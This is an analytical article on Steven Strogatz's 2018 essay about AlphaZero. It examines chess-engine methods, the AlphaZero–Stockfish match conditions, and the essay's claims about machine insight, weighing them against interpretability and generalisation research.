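# "One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine": Steven Strogatz's 2018 essay on AlphaZero

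## What the essay says and where it came from

"One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine" is an essay by the American mathematician Steven Strogatz, published in the New York Times on 26 December 2018. It is about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Strogatz argued that AlphaZero played with something like insight, and that later programs might bring the same quality to mathematics and science. He also argued that people would keep up with these programs for a time and then fall behind.

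Strogatz is a professor of applied mathematics at Cornell University, known among researchers for his work on networks and dynamical systems (systems that change over time by fixed rules). He has also written several books and a series of New York Times columns for general readers, and The Believer's *An Interview with Steven Strogatz* suggests that he might rank his work as a populariser above his research.

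A paper on AlphaZero prompted Strogatz's essay. DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had announced the program on 5 December 2017 in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Critics doubted that the match conditions had been fair to Stockfish. *Science* published the reviewed version on 6 December 2018, and outlets including Fortune (2018) covered it. Less than three weeks later, in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, Strogatz (2018) told readers to consider those doubts dispelled.

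The piece was probably a signed essay in the science pages of the Times, outside the opinion section. Its web address places it under science, and the link that the chess forum ChessTalk (2018) posted on the day of publication points to the Science section. The author's note at the foot calls it an essay. People often call it an op-ed, perhaps because Strogatz's own *Essays* page tags it that way. But that page also tags his later Times articles on Pi Day and on an arithmetic puzzle as op-eds, so the tag is weak evidence of where the newspaper put any of them.

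### The book behind it

Strogatz adapted the essay from *Infinite Powers*, his popular history of calculus, published in 2019. AlphaZero appears late in the book and is a small part of it. The description of *Infinite Powers* on Strogatz's site covers topics from ancient Greece to gravitational waves but doesn't mention AI. Book Companion's *Infinite Powers*, a reader's guide, lists AlphaZero under chapter 11, and Ananthaswamy, reviewing the book for *Nature*, describes it as ending with the links between calculus, AI and machine learning. Barany (2019), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, classes the same material as "speculative futures".

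The newspaper essay and the book differ more in the context they give AlphaZero than in what they say about it. The newspaper version sets it beside Garry Kasparov and mentions calculus only in the author's note, in the title of the book. *Steven H. Strogatz* (O'Kane, 2021) reports that the book discusses AlphaZero and its "apparent intuition" as part of the future of calculus, along with the coiling of DNA and a proof by the Russian mathematician Sofia Kovalevskaya, who showed that the behaviour of some physical systems is impossible to predict even though they follow exact laws. Readers of the book therefore encounter AlphaZero alongside a known limit on what mathematics can predict.

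Although the *Science* paper prompted the essay, Strogatz gives AlphaZero's score against Stockfish from the earlier match, twenty-eight wins and seventy-two draws. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had printed that score in January 2018. Perhaps he wrote the sentence for the book before the new results were out, and it carried over into the essay.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Traditional engines combine an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is for each side, with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

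The crudest evaluation function counts material. By convention, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value, because losing it loses the game. Suppose White has a king, a rook and three pawns, and Black has a king, a bishop and four pawns. White's pieces add up to 8 and Black's to 7, so the score is +1 for White.

It is White's turn, and the rook can capture a pawn guarded by a black bishop. The capture makes the count 8 to 6, or +2, but if the bishop then takes the rook, White has 3 points left against 6, and the score is −3. An engine that counts right after its own move will take the pawn, while one that also tries Black's replies will score the capture at −3 and choose a quiet move that keeps the +1. Tree search extends this procedure: try each move, each reply and each answer to the reply, score the positions at the ends of the branches,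 and work backwards, assuming that each player picks their own best move.

The number of positions grows fast as the search deepens. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, three moves by each side lead to 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, so it would need less than four seconds for these. One further move by each side raises the time to about 55 minutes. Real engines skip branches that cannot change the choice, so they search much deeper than this calculation suggests. But every search stops somewhere, and at that point the engine has to rely on its evaluation function instead of playing out the rest of the game.

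Material alone is a poor measure of who is winning, because a player can be a rook ahead and about to be checkmated. Programmers therefore added terms for king safety, piece activity, pawn structure and control of the centre, each with a weight that sets how much material, measured in pawns, it can outweigh. For decades these terms and weights came from human chess knowledge. Strength that comes mainly from examining very many positions is called brute force, and Strogatz uses the phrase for the whole line of engines before AlphaZero.

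AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of those engines' handwritten rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. AlphaZero trains through self-play, in which it plays both sides of a game. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network gives higher scores to positions like the winner's and lower scores to positions like the loser's. After millions of games the network scores positions well, even though no programmer specified how much a safe king is worth. AlphaZero still searches ahead, but it examines far fewer positions than Stockfish does.

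### Deep Blue as the foil

Strogatz illustrates the old kind of engine with the first game of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, then the world champion. Deep Blue, he writes, "greedily accepted" a rook for a bishop and lost sixteen moves later. The game record confirms this. Deep Blue's bishop took the rook on move 30, and Deep Blue's team resigned after Kasparov's 45th move. By the usual count of piece values, Deep Blue came out of the exchanges a point ahead, with a rook for a bishop and a pawn. But that count didn't include the danger from two white pawns near the black king, one of which ended the game by advancing to the seventh rank.

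Strogatz's example is an excellent illustration of what counting material can miss, but it gives a selective picture of Deep Blue, because it comes from the first game, the only one Kasparov won. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½, and in the second game it did the opposite of what Strogatz describes. On moves 36 and 37, it passed up a line that would have won two pawns and instead kept a grip on the position that left Black with no counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suspected a human grandmaster had intervened.

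Strogatz writes that Deep Blue could out-compute Kasparov but not outthink him. He leaves out the second game of their 1997 match, which would have complicated his story, because during that game Kasparov took one of the machine's moves for the product of human thought. Since a brute-force machine could give that impression, the impression alone is weak evidence that a later machine had something more than brute force. Still, the contrast Strogatz draws was common. Scientific American, reporting on the *Science* paper the day it appeared, also contrasted Deep Blue's "sheer computing power" with newer programs that learn.

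### The argument in seven steps

Strogatz does not number his points, and he moves between reporting, judging and forecasting with little warning. Here is his argument in order.

1. Earlier engines were strong but had no understanding, because people supplied their principles. The second half is fact: in the engines that Strogatz describes, programmers had built in what to value and what to avoid. The first half is interpretation, and it rests on a premise he does not argue for, namely that principles taken over from someone else do not amount to understanding. Human players get most of theirs from teachers and books.

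2. AlphaZero found the principles itself. DeepMind gave it the rules and no human games, and it became stronger than Stockfish. That much is fact. Whether the numbers in its network amount to "principles", in the sense in which a chess teacher has principles, is interpretation. Strogatz states it flatly at first. Later he writes only that the program "gives every appearance" of having discovered some.

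3. Its play seemed to express insight. This is interpretation, and Strogatz marks it as such with "seemed to" and, a little further on, "almost as if". His evidence is a matter of style. AlphaZero played gambits (offers of material in the opening), took risks, and in one game withdrew its queen to a far corner in the middle of its own attack, after which Stockfish had no defence. He adds that it examined far fewer positions a second than its opponent. Such language was already in the air, and DeepMind had itself written of the program's "creative response to chess".

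4. Similar programs may find truths in science and medicine. Here the forecasting starts, in the form of a question about cancer, consciousness, the immune system and the genome. Strogatz calls the early signs encouraging and offers two, both from *Nature Medicine* in August 2018. One program classified diseases of the retina from eye scans as accurately as experts do. The other flagged strokes and bleeding in the brain on CT scans with accuracy comparable to that of human experts, 150 times faster. These are facts, but they support something smaller than the forecast, since both programs matched judgements that doctors could already make and neither found out anything new about eyes or strokes.

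5. The programs cannot explain themselves. For AlphaZero in 2018 this was a fair report, and Strogatz limits it in time with "Not yet, at least." He draws two consequences. People cannot tell whether to trust a program when they do not know why it works, and an answer without a reason leaves them dissatisfied even when it is right. Mathematicians, he notes, had met the second problem decades earlier, with a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem about maps.

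6. A later program might give beautiful, explanatory proofs. Strogatz calls this imagined descendant AlphaInfinity and dates it to "perhaps" the not too distant future. It is pure prediction. AlphaInfinity would show why a theorem is true as well as that it is, and so would remove the complaint about programs that cannot explain themselves.

7. People would eventually stop being able to follow. Machines get faster while human neurons do not, so the good period "may not last". Scientists could still check the machine's predictions against experiments, but they would be spectators, and AlphaInfinity would seem to them like an oracle. The subtitle carries the same warning: the new age of insight is one that, "for humans, may not last long".

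The last two steps are in more tension than Strogatz acknowledges. If AlphaInfinity can make the reasons for things plain, its growing power should help people keep up, at least for a while. For human insight to fade after that, some truths must have no explanation short or simple enough for a human mind, however good the explainer. Strogatz asks readers to suppose that deeper patterns exist and that only a far superior intelligence can predict them, but he gives no argument that the world is like that. The one reason he gives, the speed of neurons, explains why people would be slow to understand, not why they would be unable to. Slow people could still work through a long explanation, though they would fall behind if new ones arrived faster than they could learn them.

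Strogatz also hedges less as the essay goes on. At first he writes only that AlphaZero "seemed" to express insight. Later he writes that AlphaInfinity would have supreme insight "like its ancestor", AlphaZero. He now treats as settled what began as a cautious remark about how some chess games looked, and his forecast depends on AlphaZero having insight. A reader who accepts only the cautious remark can still accept that machines will become far stronger at mathematics, but loses the reason for expecting their proofs to be illuminating, since that expectation comes from the chess.

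Strogatz wants reasons as well as answers in his other work too, which suggests that people, like machines, have long produced answers without insight. O'Kane quotes a line from *Infinite Powers* about how mathematicians make discoveries: "First comes intuition. Rigor comes later." The four-colour proof troubled people because it was rigorous but offered no intuition. In the interview with The Believer, Strogatz credits Newton with making calculus so mechanical that people can do it without knowing what they are doing, and he regrets that many students do it that way.

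Barany's complaint about the book also applies to the essay. He finds that the book's prose often verges on the mystical, with calculus unlocking secrets, when in practice calculus works because skilled people choose simplifications that suit the problem. The essay likewise has an oracle and revelations, and it treats nature as a store of hidden patterns that a strong enough mind could read. On Barany's view, applied mathematics also involves deciding what to ignore and what would count as an answer, and people might keep doing that work for longer than Strogatz suggests when he imagines them as spectators.

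Strogatz quotes Kasparov in support, but Kasparov reached a different conclusion. *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018), the commentary that accompanied the *Science* paper, praises AlphaZero for a style that "reflects the truth" of the game rather than the prejudices of programmers. Strogatz adopts that judgement but leaves out the closing lines, where Kasparov warns that outside a closed system like chess an AI will sometimes miss the exceptions to its own rules, and concludes that people and machines should combine their strengths.

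## How AlphaZero played and whether the contrast with brute force holds

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind first described AlphaZero in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A year later they published a second account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*. The method is nearly the same in both, but the match results differ.

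### The network and the search

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number v, which predicts the result for the side to move. This number ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw.

The search grows a tree of positions from the one on the board, in many short passes called simulations. In each pass the program walks down the tree, and at every position s it takes the move a for which this sum is largest:

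Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result predicted so far for lines that begin with the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts how many of them continued with the move. C sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves with good predicted results, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that prediction to the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

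Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and C is 1.25. Move A has 80 visits, an average of 0.10 and a network probability of 50%, so its average plus its bonus is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Move B has 15 visits, an average of 0.05 and a probability of 20%, so its total is 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21. B gets the next visit even though its average is lower. After four more visits B's bonus falls to 0.13, and the search returns to A unless B's average has risen. In the *Science* version, C starts at 1.25 and passes 5 after a million visits, so longer searches also become wider. Albert Silver (2018) highlighted this feature for ChessBase's readers in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*.

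The network learns from the search. In self-play AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The training procedure then adjusted the network's numbers, written θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, p is the network's list of move probabilities, and π is the share of visits that the search gave each move. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the search gave 70% of its visits to a move the network had given a probability of 10%, that move adds 1.61 to the second term. If the network had given it 70%, it would have added only 0.25. The last term, weighted by a constant c, discourages very large values in θ. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find, which then improves later searches.

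DeepMind ran this training for nine hours, generating the games on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. A single chip would have needed about five years. Although the algorithm was general, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How Stockfish 8 chose its moves

Stockfish 8, which AlphaZero played in 2017, was a traditional engine with a handwritten evaluation function. Its programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Its search followed the single best line for both sides, whereas AlphaZero's averages over the lines it has looked at. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network sometimes misjudges a position badly. A search for the single best line can carry the worst of those errors back to the choice of move, while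 an average tends to cancel them out.

"Brute force" is a poor description of Stockfish's search, because the program skips most of the positions it could examine. For instance, if one side could pass its turn and still stand well, Stockfish cuts the branch short, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. On the chess-programming forum TalkChess, Peter Martan ran a Stockfish variant on a position that FWCC had posted in December 2017 in *AlphaZero SF game 10 Does Your Engine Find 29Qh3?*. The program reached a nominal depth of 40 half-moves after about 9.5 billion positions. With thirty legal moves a turn and no pruning, that many positions would not cover even seven half-moves. Both programs skipped nearly all the positions they could have examined, Stockfish by rules that people had written and AlphaZero by probabilities that it had learned.

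### The two matches

Although Strogatz uses the 2017 score, his search speeds come from the 2018 paper. The conditions changed a good deal in between.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Rating lead this implies | about 100 points | about 52 points |
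| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already examined | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions a second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80,000 and 70 million | 60,000 and 60 million |

Strogatz may have taken the old score from Kasparov, whose editorial in *Science* also gives 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, although it accompanied the paper with the new result. AlphaZero did lose other games to Stockfish in 2017. The preprint reports 1,200 games from twelve popular human openings, of which AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. In one line of the Sicilian Defence it did worse than Stockfish as Black, winning three games and losing seven.

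Chess professionals had objected to the 2017 conditions within days. In a statement printed in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said that a fixed minute per move disabled the code Stockfish uses to decide when to spend more time on a move. He added that the version was a year old and had far too little memory for the number of threads it was running. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura likened the difference in hardware to that between a Google supercomputer and a laptop. He and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, also thought the match would have been closer if Stockfish had had its opening book, a stored library of good opening moves.

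The new matches addressed most of these objections. Stockfish managed its own time, had 32 times as much memory as before, and ran as it had in the 2016 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main public contest for engines. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won all of these matches. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish began to win a substantial number of games as White once it had the book, so Strogatz's "crushed again" slightly overstates the result. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

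Albert Silver called the new result roughly the same as the old one and put the lead at 104 rating points. AlphaZero's 574½ points out of 1,000 give a lead of about 52 by the standard formula. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger player, but its lead was half that of the first match. Better conditions for Stockfish may explain part of the drop, and so may the longer games, since strong engines draw more often when they have more time.

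Some doubts remained because DeepMind ran the matches itself, published 210 of the games and never released the program. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), the engine programmer Daniel Shawul asked for the code and the trained network so that anyone could test them. DeepMind's Matthew Lai replied that the program was too closely tied to Google's own systems, and that the published pseudocode was enough to reproduce the method. Stockfish 10 had also come out a few weeks before the essay, and Kaufman expected it to beat AlphaZero. Lai, posting as matthewlai (2018), answered that DeepMind could not have tested against engines that did not yet exist. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't support the essay's claim that AlphaZero was the best player ever.

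The statement "Consider those concerns dispelled" was therefore right about the time controls, the memory and the opening book. It was premature about independent testing and the newest Stockfish, and it did not address the hardware.

### Smarter or faster?

Strogatz writes that AlphaZero won "by thinking smarter, not faster". It examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. That comparison leaves out how much computation each program did per position.

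Judging by the published size of its network, AlphaZero did about 90 trillion multiplications a second, roughly half the maximum for its four TPUs. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* describes a first layer followed by 38 more of equal size. Each of the 38 computes 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each number depends on 256 numbers from that square and from each of its eight neighbours. That takes 64 × 256 × 9 × 256, or about 37.7 million, multiplications per layer, and 1.43 billion for all 38. The first layer and the output layers bring the total to about 1.5 billion per position, and AlphaZero processed 60,000 positions a second.

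Stockfish had 44 cores running at 2.2 billion cycles a second, or about 1,600 cycles for each of the 60 million positions it searched per second. At a generous four operations per cycle, that is about 6,500 operations per position. AlphaZero did over 200,000 times as much arithmetic on each position, and over 200 times as much in total. An anonymous estimate in the 2017 forum thread *Alpha Zero* had put the hardware advantage at 100 times or more. In the time-handicap games, AlphaZero still did more than 20 times Stockfish's arithmetic with a tenth of the time, and about eight times as much with a thirtieth, when it fell behind.

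This doesn't make the match a fraud, because Stockfish could not have used a TPU, which does very simple arithmetic very efficiently. Silver and colleagues state in *Science* that each program ran on the hardware its makers had designed it for. The machines were also not far apart in price. Albert Silver matched each TPU to a graphics card costing about $1,200, while Intel listed processors like the two in Stockfish's machine at around $4,000 each. But the arithmetic does change what the contrast with brute force means, because AlphaZero was far more selective about positions but did an enormous calculation at each one.

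DeepMind also became more careful on this point. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero "compensates" for its lower speed by concentrating on the most promising lines, but in *Science* they wrote that it "may compensate". Strogatz states as fact that AlphaZero was "wiser, knowing what to think about and what to ignore."

### The queen in the corner

Strogatz's main example is the tenth game published with the preprint, in which AlphaZero had White. AlphaZero gave up a pawn on move 7. On move 19 it left a knight where the black king could take it, and Stockfish did. By move 26 Stockfish was a knight and a pawn ahead, but its king was exposed, and its queen's rook and remaining knight had not moved.

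On move 25 the white queen gave check from h4. The black pawn on g5 could not capture it, because that would have exposed the king on h6 to a white bishop. Stockfish moved the king to g6, which freed the pawn to capture the queen. The queen would be safe from immediate capture on only three squares, d4, h2 and h1, and AlphaZero moved it to h1, in the corner.

The essay presents this as a strange voluntary retreat in the middle of an attack. The game score shows that the queen had to move, though h1 was still a surprising choice. Its point became clear over the next three moves. White's bishop went to e4 with the queen behind it on the long diagonal, the players traded bishops, and Black's recapture opened the file in front of the white queen, which returned to h3 with a strong attack.

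Engine analysis from the time doesn't support Strogatz's claim that Stockfish was "doomed" however it replied. In the same TalkChess thread, Eelco de Groot used a version of Stockfish to analyse the position one move after the retreat. At a depth of 40 half-moves, it gave White an advantage of about two-thirds of a pawn, so Black's position was uncomfortable but not lost. Martan thought Black went wrong two moves after the retreat, by putting a bishop on g6, and again on move 30, when the queen took a pawn on the far side of the board.

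These evaluations come from the kind of engine that had just misjudged the game, so they don't prove that Black was safe either. Just before White moved the queen to h3, one Stockfish derivative examined 28 billion positions and still rated the game exactly level, while other engines already rated White clearly ahead. That error is better evidence for AlphaZero's judgement than the claim of a forced win. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that most of the games followed the same pattern, with Stockfish rating its position as fine for about twenty moves before that position quickly collapsed.

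The ending was less theatrical than Strogatz's image of a matador and a beast. AlphaZero won Black's rook on its starting square on move 39, then played on for 17 more moves with a rook against a knight before Stockfish resigned.

### How romantic was it?

Romantic chess is the nineteenth-century style of sacrificing pieces for a quick attack on the king. The best support for Strogatz's use of the word comes from the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes Sadler on how AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power". He explains this in less romantic terms, saying that AlphaZero keeps its own pieces mobile, restricts its opponent's, and will give up material early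 for gains that arrive much later. He also says that it excels in positions that call for "feeling", "insight" or "intuition", almost three weeks before Strogatz's essay described it in similar terms.

Kasparov's editorial agrees on the main point, that AlphaZero put the activity of its pieces above material. Kasparov adds that it preferred positions that "to my eye looked risky and aggressive". The qualifier "to my eye" is apt, because AlphaZero lost only six games in a thousand, so these positions were not very risky for it.

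AlphaZero's games vary in style. McGourty describes one in which Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices, but also an endgame masterclass and a long defence. The ten games released in 2017 lasted 77 moves on average, and AlphaZero won all of them, although 72 of the match's 100 games were drawn. When AlphaZero played itself, it came to prefer the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess, which Vladimir Kramnik had used to take Kasparov's title in 2000. "Romantic" fits some of the sacrifices well, but it describes selected highlights more accurately than AlphaZero's play as a whole.

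### What became of the contrast

In his 2017 statement to Doggers, Romstad guessed that volunteers might pool their computers to train an open program like AlphaZero. Volunteers began doing this in 2018 with Leela Chess Zero, working from DeepMind's published description. The program won the TCEC title in 2019 and in spring 2020, which settled the doubt about whether the method worked outside DeepMind.

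Stockfish then took the title back in the summer of 2020, still using its handwritten evaluation. A much-improved engine of the old kind could still beat a strong engine of AlphaZero's kind in public competition, a year and a half after Strogatz wrote as if the question were settled.

That August, Stockfish's developers added a neural network. It is far smaller than AlphaZero's and runs on ordinary processors. Because a chess move changes only a few squares, the program updates the network's first layer after each move instead of recomputing it, so it can still search tens of millions of positions a second. Later versions of the network learned partly from Leela's games, and in 2024 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether. Kaufman had predicted in 2018 that the strongest engine would combine a neural network with traditional search.

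Stockfish went on winning TCEC finals through at least 2025. Training replaced the people who wrote its rules for king safety and pawn structure, as Strogatz expected, but Stockfish kept the fast, pruned search that he called brutish. It was the strongest engine in the years after his essay, faster than AlphaZero and a better player than Leela.

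## Whether AlphaZero showed insight

Match results can show how strong AlphaZero was, but not whether it had insight. Strogatz never defines the word, which covers several abilities that often go together in people. A good chess coach has the judgement to pick out at a glance the two or three moves that deserve thought. The coach also knows the general principles that make those moves good, can transfer them to a position unlike any in the books, and can explain them to a pupil.

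A program could have one aspect of insight without the others, and philosophers disagree about which matters most. An essay in Boston Review quotes one account of mathematical understanding as the ability to reason successfully, and another as the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof. AlphaZero might satisfy the chess version of the first account but not the second.

### Taught and self-taught

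Strogatz credits AlphaZero with insight partly because it found its principles for itself, while programmers supplied Stockfish's. By that standard, most chess players would lack understanding too, because they were taught their principles. But a player can understand a principle that someone else explained, as Kasparov understood king safety after learning about it from a coach.

Suppose DeepMind had copied the numbers in AlphaZero's trained network onto a second machine. The second machine would play exactly as the first did without having discovered anything. If the first had insight, the second would seem to have it too. The real AlphaZero was in much the same position when it played Stockfish, because the training procedure had already produced the discoveries and the network no longer changed.

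Discovering a rule could still be evidence of understanding. A program that follows a rule someone else wrote may be applying it blindly, but a procedure that arrives at the rule from wins and losses alone must be responding to something that makes moves good. This supports Strogatz's view, though it leaves open whether the procedure produced general principles or an enormous stock of patterns that usually work. Only tests of the finished program can determine which it produced.

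### The first readers

Most of the early response was people sharing the essay. Someone reposted it to an Australian mailing list, and a chess blogger reposted it in *Latest Developments in Chess-Playing Algorithms in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), calling it frightening and comparing AlphaZero to the Terminator. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Take a Step Forward with DeepMind's AlphaZero!*, a post on a City University of New York blog, describes Strogatz as raising the possibility that AI had "the beginnings of insight", a milder claim than the one he makes by the end of the essay.

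Hassabis (2018), the head of DeepMind, called the essay thoughtful the day after it appeared, and in the same post compared AI to the Hubble telescope. A telescope helps astronomers understand things without understanding anything itself, so he praised the essay without endorsing its main claim.

Two bloggers questioned the essay's claim that AlphaZero gave humankind its first glimpse of "an awesome new kind of intelligence". Bill Benzon (2018), in *AlphaZero: Chess belongs to the machines, now more than ever before*, commented only "Hmmmm.... Really?" John Naughton, in *Reflections on AlphaGoZero*, thought the program undeniably remarkable but found it unsurprising that machines do well in a domain as narrow as board games.

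In *Finesse of a Virtuoso, Power of a Machine* (2019), Jeffery Hodges called the essay "over-romanticized" and complained that it gives a personality to a machine that is not a person. He misquoted the essay, which he partly acknowledged by mentioning his "re-wording". Strogatz had written that ordinary engines have no real understanding of chess, and Hodges changed this to say that they seem to have it. The misquotation doesn't undermine his complaint about tone, since Strogatz did write of finesse and of a matador. But none of the four abilities obviously requires being a person.

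The technology writer Ben Dickson gave the fullest reply in January 2019, in TechTalks' *The problem with anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence*. Dickson admired AlphaZero but thought that describing it in human terms would give readers false expectations. He denied that its play was intuitive, beautiful or romantic, and quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee on how AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, took no pleasure in beating a champion. This confuses what a player feels with how it plays. A player who feels nothing on winning may still have judged the position well, and spectators can find a game beautiful whatever the players felt.

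Dickson's other points are more substantial. He wrote that AlphaZero has no mental model of the game and merely optimises for a result. Stockfish is "much closer" to the principles that human players know, because programmers wrote those principles into it. He added that general problem-solving needs common sense and abstract thought, and that AI was very far from achieving it. That last judgement looks much worse after the AI proofs of 2026.

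Very few mathematicians, philosophers or leading chess players seem to have published replies, and apart from Dickson's, the responses are only a few lines each. Better evidence came later, from experiments. Kasparov had written that chess was still a "laboratory of cognition", and researchers, many of them at DeepMind, began to use AlphaZero that way.

### Judging which moves deserve attention

Judgement is the best supported of the four abilities, because a search that skips nearly every position can succeed only if it skips the right ones. AlphaZero's judgement comes from the move probabilities that guide its search.

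AlphaZero plays far worse without search. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts the drop at about 1,000 rating points when the program plays directly from the network's move probabilities. By the standard formula, a player rated that far below an opponent scores about three points in a thousand games. AlphaZero also needed to search far more positions than any person could. Its judgement was good enough to make a large search efficient, but that is a lesser skill than a grandmaster's ability to find a strong move after considering a handful of positions.

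### Chess principles inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion. They took positions from human games and computed a value for each concept, such as how mobile the pieces are or whether a player threatens checkmate. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's own handwritten evaluation. They then asked whether a very simple formula could recover the value from the numbers inside the network:

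c ≈ w · z + b

Here c is the concept's value, z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for the position, and w is a list of weights, most of which the method pushes to zero. The formula is too simple to compute chess concepts by itself. If it can predict a concept from z but not directly from the position, the network has already computed most of the concept.

McGrath and colleagues scored each formula on 30,000 positions that they had not used to fit it. The score, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once AlphaZero had trained for long enough, which means the squared errors added up to less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. AlphaZero's training used no human games and none of Stockfish's code.

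This poses a problem for Dickson, because if a simple formula can recover most of Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's network, then AlphaZero wasn't so far from the principles that people know. The network also carried information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and this became easier to read from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before the search starts. That is a model of the game in a modest sense, though it doesn't show whether the model resembles a person's.

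It is less clear that the network uses these concepts. A formula of this kind finds correlations, so it might detect something that tends to accompany king safety, for example, even if the network doesn't represent king safety itself. McGrath and colleagues make this point, and call the question of what a network is "really" computing philosophically tricky. Some concepts, especially those involving pawns, hardly showed up at all.

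A later experiment dealt with part of this problem by changing the network's internal numbers instead of only reading them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used puzzles that chess players had grouped by strategic theme, with 100 for each theme. They found a direction in the network's numbers that corresponded to a concept, shifted the numbers slightly in that direction, and checked which move the network then preferred. It picked the right move more often, and the improvement was largest for the directions that had identified their concept most accurately. So at least some of these concepts affect what AlphaZero plays. The network holds principles in the sense that it has separate, usable representations of general features of a position, even if it has nothing like a coach's stated rules.

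### Positions unlike the ones it trained on

Strogatz returned to the question of understanding in a podcast interview with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published as Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). He asked what would count as evidence that an AI system understands something. Mitchell answered that there may be no single thing called real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had divided understanding into 25 types. A system can understand in one way but not in another, and deep understanding might mean understanding in many of these ways.

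Mitchell also distinguished performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform without being competent, which a teacher can discover by changing the problem slightly. A student who knows the material can also freeze in the exam. AlphaZero's match results are evidence of performance. Strogatz's examples came from games that it won, where a gap in its competence would be hardest to see.

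Zahavy and colleagues gave AlphaZero a heavily altered problem. They assembled two sets of chess puzzles that strong engines handle badly, although people, who are much weaker players overall, can solve most of them. The larger set had 53 positions. In one, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White can draw by moving the king around on white squares and loses by doing anything else. AlphaZero's network gave every legal move in this position about the same probability and predicted a win for White. After searching, the program predicted a loss.

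| Version of AlphaZero | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Self-play that also started from the puzzle positions | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Trained on some Penrose-set puzzles, tested on others | not tested | 88.24% |
| Trained on one Penrose position, tested on another | not tested | 11.76% |

The second row shows that the program could learn to solve nearly all of the Penrose set by playing out the starting positions, which Zahavy and colleagues gave it without the solutions. It could also solve new puzzles after practising on a good mixture of similar ones. But it rarely applied the idea from one Penrose position to a less similar one. A person who has grasped that the king can shuffle safely behind a blocked position would probably recognise the idea elsewhere.

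The puzzle results are limited evidence, because chess players had designed or collected the puzzles to fool computers, and the experiments used a faster training set-up that produces a weaker AlphaZero. Still, they resemble the results of Mitchell's student, who does well until the problem changes.

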